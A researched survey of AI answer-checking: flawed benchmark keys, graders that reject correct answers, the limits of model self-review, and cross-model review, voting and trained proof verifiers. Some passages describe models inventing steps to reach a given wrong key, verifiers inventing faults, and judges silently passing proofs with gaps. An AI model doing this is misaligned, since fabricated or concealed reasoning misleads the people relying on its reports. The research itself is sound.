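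Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes the exam's successor, HLE-Diamond, as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that 500 of them test reasoning and 500 test knowledge, and that a language model grades each answer by checking whether it matches the key. Any error that the refinement missed therefore directly affects the scores.

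Reviews of another benchmark, FrontierMath, appear to have missed many errors. The benchmark consists of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a researcher hours or days. Its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, had expert mathematicians review every problem, then had a random sample reviewed again and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June and described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, fixed 135 problems and dropped 12 others, together 42% of the original 350.

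A likely reason for the jump from 5% to 42% is that checking the answer to such a problem can take about as much work as solving it, and few reviewers can spare days for each one. The two reviews may also have counted slightly different things, but that is unlikely to explain so large a jump.

Models' answers can help narrow down which reference answers to check for errors. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models on statistics exams, a person reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key. The review found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in two other exams.

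This method works better with stronger models. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong and a model's answer never matches a wrong key. A model that solves 60% of the questions will disagree with the key on 43% of them, and the key will be wrong in only about 12% of those disagreements. A model that solves 95% will disagree on just under 10% of the questions, and the key will be wrong in about half of those cases. The method misses a wrong key when the models make the same mistake, so Zhai and colleagues did not treat agreement among models as proof that an answer was right.

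Catching an error in a reference answer takes less work before the answer enters the key. The mathematicians who wrote questions for *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) had to write out full solutions, which neither the models nor the other contributors saw during the evaluation. The only purpose was to make the contributors think through their derivations, and in several cases this revealed a mistake and the answer was corrected.

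### When a correct answer looks different

Even with a correct reference answer, a program that compares too literally can reject a correct response, such as "±2" when the reference writes the same answer differently. Yan and colleagues tested a rule-based program that did poorly even with a correct reference for every question.

Factual questions have the same problem. In a pilot for *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, people labelled 141 answers as correct or incorrect. Exact matching against the reference list rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, or 42%, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accepting any answer that contained a reference rejected only 19 correct answers, but accepted two wrong ones.

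Some of the correct answers were paraphrases, and others were missing from an incomplete list or conflicted with a reference that was partly wrong. In a later test, a judge gave a correct answer no credit because the references were out of date. A judge given only the reference list cannot detect any of these gaps.

The study therefore proposes a grader called FactForm, which accepts an answer that matches a reference and looks for other evidence when there is no match. It searches Wikipedia using only the question, so that the answer cannot influence what it finds. It then condenses the results into a short factual note. A language model fills in a fixed form about the answer, the references and the note, and a program turns the form into a score. The table gives estimates from 384 fresh answers that two people labelled by looking up the facts. Some graders give partial credit, which counts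 here as a fraction of an error.

| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Answer contains a reference | 28% | 6% |
| Judge with references, yes or no | 20% | 3% |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% |

FactForm makes the smallest average error, so it gives a fairer estimate of how many answers are right. But someone filtering answers to hard questions would do better with the yes-or-no judge, which is stricter. When the model solves 60% of the questions, the formula for precision gives 95% for FactForm and 98% for the yes-or-no judge. When the model solves 10%, the figures are 58% and 77%.

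False rejections also do harm when people use the grades to tune a system. The pilot used exact-match grades to choose rules for estimating how likely each answer was to be right. If a system withheld answers rated below 80%, using these rules instead of the model's own stated confidence would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100, but only 8 more wrong ones. A repeat on new questions found a much smaller effect in the same direction, which could have been due to chance.

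Mathematical answers, unlike explanations, have standard forms, so the simplest fix is to specify the form in advance. FrontierMath requires the model to submit a short program that returns an object of a stated type, such as an integer or a symbolic expression, so wording doesn't affect the grade. For the quadratic, a teacher could ask for "the set of all real solutions". Then {2, −2} and {−2, 2} are the same answer, and 2 alone is clearly not enough.

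### When the model works backwards from the answer

Besides misleading judges and graders, a reference answer can mislead a model that is writing a solution, which may invent steps to reach the answer it was given. Suppose the key for 3x² − 12 = 0 wrongly lists x = 4 and x = −4, and a teacher asks a model for a worked solution that reaches it. The model might add 12 to both sides to get 3x² = 12, divide by 3 to get x² = 4, and conclude that x = 4 or x = −4 because squaring removes the sign. Every step is sound except the last, which omits the square root, and the true remark about signs helps hide the error.

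Bayes' rule explains why we should expect this. Suppose a good model makes 100 attempts without seeing the key. Ninety reach ±2 by sound steps, one reaches ±4 by forgetting the root, and nine reach other answers. Conditioning on the key's wrong answer, ±4, leaves only the faulty attempt. A correct key would have kept the 90 sound attempts and removed the faulty one.

Wrong reference answers are a problem for the training method of Zelikman and colleagues, which shows the model the listed answer whenever the model's own answer differs. If the listed answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is given a false hint. With 5% of listed answers wrong and a model that solves 95% of the problems, about half of the hints would be false, and any reasoning the model invented to reach those wrong answers would go into the next round of training.

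Faulty reasoning can also produce a wrong reference answer, as in one question that Zhai and colleagues corrected. It concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asked what share of the proposals would be accepted if the same model served as both draft and target. In theory all of them would be, but the answer key gave a figure below 100%. The accompanying solution attributed this to small numerical differences between two ways a graphics chip multiplies matrices. Those differences exist, but they are irrelevant to a question about the algorithm.

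A correct answer can also come with faulty steps. Of the mathematics questions that Zhai and colleagues did not pass unchanged, 60% had a valid answer and 66% had an invalid written solution, often because it left out necessary information. At least a quarter therefore had both. Human contributors wrote these solutions, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would reach a correct answer through faulty steps.

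Wrong keys that are nearly right are probably the most likely to mislead a model. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason before grading, it followed random replacement keys on SciQ less often than before but plausible ones more often. But on PopQA, another set of factual questions, the drop in accuracy under plausible swaps shrank from 11 points to 2. GPT-4o was grading answers in these tests, not writing solutions, but a key of ±4 for this equation is much more like a plausible swap, such as Jens Lehmann, than a random one, such as Joyce John II.

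It is safer to have the model solve the problem before it sees the reference answer. If the two answers agree, the model can go on to write the solution. If they differ, a person should check both instead of asking the model for steps that lead to the reference answer. The model also needs permission to decline. When Zhai and colleagues used models to propose corrections, they told the models to leave the answer empty if uncertain rather than guess.

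For an equation there is also a quicker test of the key itself: substituting 4 into 3x² − 12 gives 36 instead of 0.

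## Why do models miss their own errors?

Substituting 4 reveals the error in the answer key because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the reasoning that produced the key. Many outputs have neither a test like this nor a reference answer. The easiest remaining option is to have the model review its own output, and researchers have disagreed for years about whether this helps.

### Where the early gains came from

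*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reported some of the first gains. The researchers had a model answer each question several times, then work backwards from each answer to a number hidden from the question. For the quadratic, this would mean telling the model that x = 2 solves 3x² − N = 0 and asking for N. An answer scored a point each time the model recovered the hidden number, and they chose the answer with the most points. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 60.8% to 65.1%.

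This method chooses among answers but does not revise them. Most of its gain disappears against a stronger baseline. Taking the most common of several answers gave the same model a score of 78.0%, and adding the backward check raised it to 78.3%.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested the more familiar procedure, in which a model answers, reviews its answer and then answers again. These are some of their results, in percent correct:

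| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

All of these models are old. Each one except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, so a drop of a point or two could be due to chance. Rewording the review request didn't produce a gain either.

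A review changes accuracy by (1 − p)·w − p·c, where p is the solve rate, w is the share of wrong answers it corrects and c is the share of correct answers it makes wrong. When p is high, even a small c can lower accuracy. GPT-4 got 191 of its 200 GSM8K questions right at the first attempt. A review that made 5% of those answers wrong would lower accuracy even if it fixed all nine wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues showed that earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure because they used the correct answer to decide when to stop. The model therefore revised an answer only if it was wrong, which makes c zero. With that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. Very little of this gain requires skill at reviewing. Each question has five options, so a model that replaced a wrong answer by trying two of the other four options at random would fix half its errors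 on average and reach 87.9%.

Another apparent gain came from a poor first request. When Huang and colleagues used an earlier study's prompts on a writing task with set constraints, review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full requirements in the first request, the first answer scored 81.8 and review lowered the score to 75.1.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, turned such objections into conditions for a fair test. The model's first answer must be the best it can give with the information available to the review, and the review can't use the correct answer. Anyone who claims that review beats other methods must also compare it with strong alternatives, such as voting. By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting alone let models correct themselves on general tasks, except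 for unusually suitable ones, such as those whose answers split into parts that are easy to check separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale training.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

The most detailed of the early experiments used problems that a program can check without error. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four types. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours points so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, the player finds a series of moves that rearranges stacked blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the objects and actions renamed.

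To test self-critique, the researchers had GPT-4 propose a solution, then asked it in a separate request whether the solution was correct. If it said no, they included its criticism and all earlier attempts in the next request, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a program checked the answers and reported either only that an answer was wrong or also what the first error was. Finally, the researchers gave GPT-4 the original question repeatedly, without feedback or history, until the program accepted an answer.

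| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Program: "wrong" | Program: first error | Same question, 15 tries | Same question, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four tasks, while the program raised it on all of them. Repeating the original question until the program accepted an answer kept most of that gain, so on these tasks the program helped mainly by determining when to stop. Blocksworld was an exception, because self-critique helped there and telling the model its first error raised the score to 87%, well above the result of 25 retries. Accurate criticism can evidently help, though Stechly and colleagues emphasize the tasks where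 it added nothing.

GPT-4's verdicts explain the losses. In graph colouring it rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, and in Mystery Blocksworld 100 of 103. The model would find a valid answer, reject it and move on to a worse one. Its acceptances were no more useful, since it accepted 4% of the correct colourings and 7% of the wrong ones. Its written criticisms of colourings often mentioned connections that didn't exist.

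A program can easily check a colouring by comparing the two ends of every connection, but a language model may not make those comparisons reliably. The fact that checking is easier than solving is therefore not enough reason to expect self-review to work.

### What newer models still miss

Current models review their work much better than GPT-4, which is several generations old, but they still leave many of their errors uncorrected. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Jain had two recent models answer each of 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, eight times. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini, produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems, but when it had to pick one of its own answers, it picked a correct one on only 41.9%.

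By Jain's figures, the model recovered 36% of the possible gain from sampling. This implies that a single answer was right about 35% of the time, so choosing among its own answers added 7 points out of a possible 20. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its possible gain. Jain reports that the gap widens as models get better at solving, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Selecting a final answer is a narrow form of review. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models working as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by typing commands and reading the results. They found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, restored the computer to its state at that point and ran the official test, so that they could compare the test result with the agent's own judgment.

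The agents checked their work over 99% of the time, but on average they detected only 61% of wrong solutions and fixed half of those. GPT-5.5's first solution was correct 49% of the time. It detected half of its wrong solutions and fixed three quarters of those. Reviewing its work raised its accuracy by almost 30 points, to 79%. When it found nothing wrong, its solution was correct 64% of the time, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.8.

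This isn't pure self-review, because running a program gives the agent outside information. Language models also judged from the transcripts whether an agent had noticed an error, and their labels matched human-corrected ones on only 77% to 87% of a small sample. But another study, *CLI-Universe* (2026), points the same way. It used a model to classify failed runs by main cause and attributed most failures of the strongest agents to poor verification.

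In the study by Luo and colleagues, the weakest agent, Qwen3.5-9B, detected 70% of its wrong solutions, a larger share than GPT-5.5 did, but repaired only 24% of the errors it detected. GPT-5.5 probably detected a smaller share because a strong model's remaining errors are subtler, which is also why tests for code miss more of them.

### Can't correct, or doesn't?

A model that leaves an error in place may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. To separate these possibilities, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If a model corrects "1 + 1 = 3" in a user's message but not in its own reply, a lack of arithmetic knowledge can't explain the failure.

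Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own reply rather than in a user's message. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, which doesn't mean that they miss 64.5% of their errors. With that blind spot, a model that recovered from 60% of the errors in users' messages would recover from 21% of the same errors in its own replies.

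Tsui traces the gap to training data. Most examples used to teach models to follow instructions are polished answers, and in five common collections the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Further training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76%. The improvement carried over to mathematics problems even though almost none of the examples were mathematical, which suggests that the model had learned a habit of correction more than new facts.

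Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error cut the average blind spot by 89% without any training. But every item in this test contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often the same prompt would make a model abandon a correct answer. Huang and colleagues found models doing this when they reviewed correct answers as well as wrong ones.

The blind spot was small or absent in reasoning models, and some recovered slightly more often from errors in their own replies. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, still had a blind spot of 41%. The missing habit of correction is therefore mainly a problem in older models and models running without extended reasoning. It can't explain much of what the agents built on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 missed, because those agents almost always checked.

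Planted errors also differ from the ones a model makes on its own. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4% to 11% of them. Changing the apparent source made no difference for the rest, so many of those errors probably came from missing knowledge.

### When the error and the review share a cause

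If a model writes "halve the 4" because it has the wrong rule for undoing a square, it may apply the same rule when it reviews the step, get 2 again and report that the step is correct.

Agents that write scientific software make a similar mistake with their own tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts by six models to write programs for finite element analysis, a method for calculating how physical structures and materials behave. The agents chose weak test cases and weak ways of deciding whether a result was right. A test that allowed too large a numerical error was the problem in only 11 attempts. An agent that has misunderstood the physics can easily write a test with the same misunderstanding.

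If models miss errors because they lack knowledge, models that are better at solving problems should also be better at finding errors. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hard2Verify*, using 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians had marked each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. When language models judged the same steps, those better at solving hard problems tended to be more accurate. The weakest judges accepted nearly every step, including the wrong ones. GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 87%.

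Older models struggled even with single steps of everyday reasoning. *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 4,640 steps, half containing one of 232 kinds of fallacy. GPT-4 classified 88% correctly, and most of the other models scored between 60% and 80%. If its mistakes were independent, a reviewer with 88% accuracy per step would judge every step of a ten-step argument correctly only about 28% of the time.

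A model that misses an error may still have the knowledge to find it, though. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), researchers searched for prompts that would help the open model GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. For all but three of the proofs, at least one of their final 12 prompts led the model to the error. This overstates how well the model would do in practice, because one success in 12 tries was enough, and running 12 prompts also gives the model 12 chances to raise a false alarm on a sound proof. But it shows that the model could recognise errors it would ordinarily have missed.

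The same study describes one way this happens, in which a judge fills a gap in a proof with its own argument and passes the proof without mentioning the gap. In the example lesson, a capable model might miss the error in "halve the 4 to get x = 2" because it knows to take the square root of 4, which also gives 2.

### When the draft steers the review

A model reviewing a draft can usually see that draft, which can influence what the model writes next. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by having models solve problems with no draft and then with a wrong draft, which they had to verify before solving the problem. Three open models had written the drafts, so most of the models tested were reading another model's mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 10 problems from the 2024 AIME and 21 from HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition,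 with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, wrong draft | HMMT, no draft | HMMT, wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 49.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B lost about two thirds of its accuracy after reading one wrong draft solution. Telling the open models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their scores on most tasks. On the Game of 24, their new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without it were. Telling a model that a draft is wrong therefore doesn't remove the draft's influence. When GPT-OSS-20B revised its own answers repeatedly, its accuracy fell from round to round, while voting among independent answers raised it.

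The two strongest models were almost unaffected on the AIME problems, but GPT-5 lost 6 points on HMMT. Cheng and colleagues tested these commercial models only on competition mathematics, where the models already scored close to the maximum, so it isn't clear how they would do on harder problems.

Developers have noticed related failures in longer proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a model asked to write and assess a proof in the same reply tended to call it correct even when a separate judge easily found flaws. The model could improve the proof once the judge had pointed out the flaws, so its difficulty was in finding them. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for attempting open mathematical problems, reports the same tendency in current coding agents that wrote and checked a proof in one session. When the check was made in a separate request, the model couldn't see the earlier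 reasoning, but it still often missed subtle flaws. Neither report gives counts for these observations, but if those in *QED* are right, the influence of the earlier reasoning is only part of the problem.

### Do models favour their own text?

A model might also accept its own errors because text in its own style seems more convincing. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested for this preference by having six models judge their own and other models' wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own errors more often than expected, given how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept.

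This result holds for wrong answers, so general leniency can't explain it. But it could come from a preference for familiar style or from shared gaps in knowledge, and the study acknowledges that it can't distinguish the two. For example, a model that misreads a shadow on an X-ray when answering is likely to misread it when judging, whoever wrote the answer.

Tsui measured the blind spot by planting the same errors, in identical wording, in either the user's message or the model's reply. Other models had written many of these errors, so the blind spot doesn't demonstrate a preference for familiar style. A model can overlook an error because of where it appears, even when the style isn't its own.

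The evidence from mathematical solutions is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's, which may reflect a preference for its own way of writing. It was also worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also caught a smaller share of errors in Gemini's solutions than in its own or the third model's. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini's errors were hard for both models to detect, so using GPT-5 as the reviewer instead of Gemini would not have removed the difficulty.

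## What makes a second look more reliable?

A different model may not help with errors as hard to find as Gemini's, but across many pairs of models, it tends to review an answer better than the model that wrote it.

### Does a different model catch more?

Lu and colleagues compared 37 open models on nine benchmarks. The models came from several families of related models in different sizes, such as Llama 3 and Qwen3. A judge saw a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them and called the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers compared judges by verifier gain, which is precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) minus the solve rate (the share of all proposed answers that are correct). For example, if the solve rate is 60%, a judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a gain of 23 points. A judge that accepts everything has a gain of zero,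 but its verdicts are 95% accurate if the solver is right 95% of the time, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to a judge's usefulness.

Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems tended to accept more of the wrong answers written by themselves or by models in their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

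Similarity between models seems to be part of the reason. Lu and colleagues measured how closely two models' solutions resembled each other and found that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were similar to their own. A model's family name is only a rough guide to this similarity. The DeepSeek models in the study, for example, were Qwen models further trained on DeepSeek's reasoning.

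Another reason may be that some models had already checked their work. The researchers found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from a separate self-review, perhaps because they had already fixed the errors they could find. The phrase counts don't measure how many errors those checks caught.

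The comparison probably overstates the value of switching families, because verifier gain also depends on the solve rate of the model being checked. The check described above gains 23 points on a model that solves 60% of its problems but only 7 on one that solves 90%. When a strong model judges other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, which leave more room for improvement and make more obvious mistakes. Someone checking a particular answer needs to know how different reviewers do on the same material.

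### Does a new session help?

Two small experiments by the same researcher held the material fixed. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them under four conditions. The table gives averages over up to three runs, with F1 in percent.

| Review | Complaints per document | Planted errors found | F1 |
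|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, first review | 5.6 | 28.3% | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | 5.5 | 22.7% | 21.7 |
| New session, with the original request | 4.3 | 21.8% | 23.8 |
| New session, document only | 4.5 | 27.1% | 28.6 |

A review in a new session scored better than a second review in the original session (28.6 against 21.7). But the first review in the original session scored 27.1, and the difference between that and 28.6 could easily be chance. The result is therefore better evidence against asking again in the same session than for starting a new one.

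Song originally reported a clear advantage over the first review as well. While reusing the data, Song found that the advantage came from one of the three runs. Song also found that the records of another run might not be genuine model output, since 92% of its complaints appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The corrected version leaves that run out.

Repeat reviews missed 73% of the planted errors in the new session and 77% in the old one. The F1 scores look especially low because Song counted complaints about real but unplanted faults as false alarms. That doesn't affect the share of planted errors found. The program that matched complaints to errors may have affected that share, though, because it compared the complaints with Korean descriptions of the errors, and many of the new-session reviews were in English.

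The follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), gave the same documents to models from other developers. One new-session review by Opus found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding a second Opus review raised the total to 64 (43%), while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85 (57%). Opus and GPT-5.4 both missed the other 65.

The two models tended to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, so if the two models had found errors independently of each other, the pair would have found about 96. Those totals also come from the most favourable pair of runs. Across all the runs, the mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and the Opus pairs found 30% to 43%, so even the worst mixed pair did slightly better than the best Opus pair.

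This still doesn't show that the difference between the models helped, because GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer. In the documents where both runs succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, had an F1 of 24.0, lower than Opus had when reviewing its own work. On this evidence, using two strong models is reasonable for anyone who can afford two reviews, but a weak model from a different developer is of little use.

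### What does a majority vote remove?

Voting needs no reviewer. Someone asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. In the early experiments by Weng and colleagues, voting accounted for nearly all the improvement that the model's backward check had seemed to produce.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 40% of its attempts, and the other 60% are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets about 6% of the votes, so with 25 attempts the correct answer wins about 99% of the time. If half of all attempts instead give the same wrong answer, the model is still right in 40% of attempts, but the correct answer wins only about 30% of the time with 25 attempts and about 14% of the time with 101.

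Taking more votes makes the model's most common answer more certain to win, whether or not it is correct. A model that habitually halves a number when it should take the square root will answer 4.5 to 3x² − 27 = 0 nearly every time, so the wrong answer will win the vote.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such repeated errors are. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on two sets of factual questions, sampling 15 answers to each question in addition to the model's main answer. They called a wrong main answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer errors where the answers varied, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Voting can therefore remove a smaller share of errors as models improve.

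Disagreement between samples is also a popular warning sign that an answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues tested it by measuring the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the probability was 0.88 for scattered errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The low figure for self-consistent errors follows almost by definition, since they produce no disagreement.

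A second model can help show whether an answer that the first model keeps repeating is right or wrong. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer only 9.6% of the time. This seems hard to reconcile with an analysis of more than 350 models that Song cites. On one leaderboard in that analysis, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

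The two figures have different denominators. The 9.6% is a share of all questions that Qwen consistently got wrong, including those Llama got right, while the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. Also, many questions in the larger analysis were multiple-choice, with few wrong answers to choose from. A second model is useful mainly because it can often answer questions the first one can't. When neither can answer correctly, they may well give the same wrong answer.

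Tan and colleagues also trained small classifiers to spot a model's errors from its internal activity. The classifiers improved when they were also given the activity of a second model as it read the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the score rose from 0.825 without a second model to 0.845 with a small Llama model, 0.869 with a large Qwen model and 0.879 with a large Llama model. The second model's size made more difference here than its family. The classifiers needed questions with known answers only for training.

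### How do you train a model to check proofs?

People can also use known verdicts to train the reviewer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes how the company DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with an answer key.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had a model write solutions. Mathematicians then graded a sample of the proofs: 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. With these grades the researchers trained a proof verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a grade. If the mathematicians' grade was s and the verifier's was s′, its reward was

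1 − |s′ − s|

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof a 0 gets full marks even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. To fix this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's written criticisms, and the researchers used those grades to train a second checker, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score so that inventing faults would lower it. The average quality score of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier itself assigned those scores. The verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before.

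Next came the model that writes the proofs. An untrained writer tended to approve its own flawed work, so the researchers made it write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and rewarded both:

0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the assessment)

The verifier graded the proof. The accuracy term was high only if the writer's grade for its own proof matched the verifier's and the meta-verifier found the writer's criticisms sound. A worthless proof that the writer grades as perfect scores 0, while the same proof with its fatal flaw correctly identified scores 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. The formula therefore rewards identifying an error over claiming the proof is correct, and rewards fixing the error most.

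As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new graded examples. The researchers produced these by running the verifier many times on each new proof and having the meta-verifier confirm or dismiss every reported fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the harshest reviews, the proof received the grade those reviews gave. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to people. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced the human graders.

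For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, reviewed each one 64 times and revised the best. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 reviews, up to a limit of 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human scored 90. On the problems it failed to solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

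Sixty-four reviews help greatly with errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If the reviews were independent, a flaw that each had a 10% chance of detecting would get past all of them only about 0.1% of the time. But a flaw that the verifier never detects will pass 64 reviews as easily as one, just as a repeated error survives a vote. The automatic grading has the same weakness, so a proof with such a flaw enters the training data as correct.

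### How many of Aletheia's accepted proofs were right?

Google DeepMind tried a similar approach on problems well beyond the contests. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a system in which one component writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it. The cycle repeats until the checker approves a solution or the system reaches its limit on attempts and reports failure. All three components use the same Gemini model.

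The researchers separated checking from solving in Aletheia because the model found flaws it had missed while solving once its earlier reasoning was hidden. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. The separation seems to have helped, since Aletheia scored higher than Google's earlier system using a similar amount of computation.

How much people can trust Aletheia's approval depends heavily on the problems. It returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems, and human experts graded those solutions as 96% accurate. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of PhD-level exercises, and just over 82% of those solutions were correct.

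The hardest trial used 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia returned solutions to 212 of them. As Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, human mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200:

| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
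| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Only 63 of the 200 were technically correct, so the precision of Aletheia's approval was 31.5%. Most of the drop from the contest figure is to be expected when correct solutions are rare. Excluding the 12 solutions without a clear verdict, Aletheia failed to produce a technically correct solution to 625 problems, and it approved a flawed solution to 137 (22%) of them. If it solved 90% of the problems in a set and approved flawed solutions to 22% of the rest, 98% of the solutions it returned would be correct.

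The 50 solutions that did not answer the intended question mostly came from faulty or ambiguous problem statements, which a better proof checker would not have fixed. Of the remaining 13, nine were for problems already solved in the literature, and four seemed to be new.

The human verdicts are not perfectly reliable either. Most members of the team were not specialists in the relevant areas, and they worked quickly to narrow the candidates down. On one problem, four mathematicians accepted Aletheia's original proof and a fifth rejected it because a key step appealed to "standard" theorems without giving details. They still disagreed after discussing it.

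Even so, the filter was useful because it cut 700 problems to 212, few enough for the experts to manage. It would have been a bad replacement for them, since more than two-thirds of the answers Aletheia approved were wrong.

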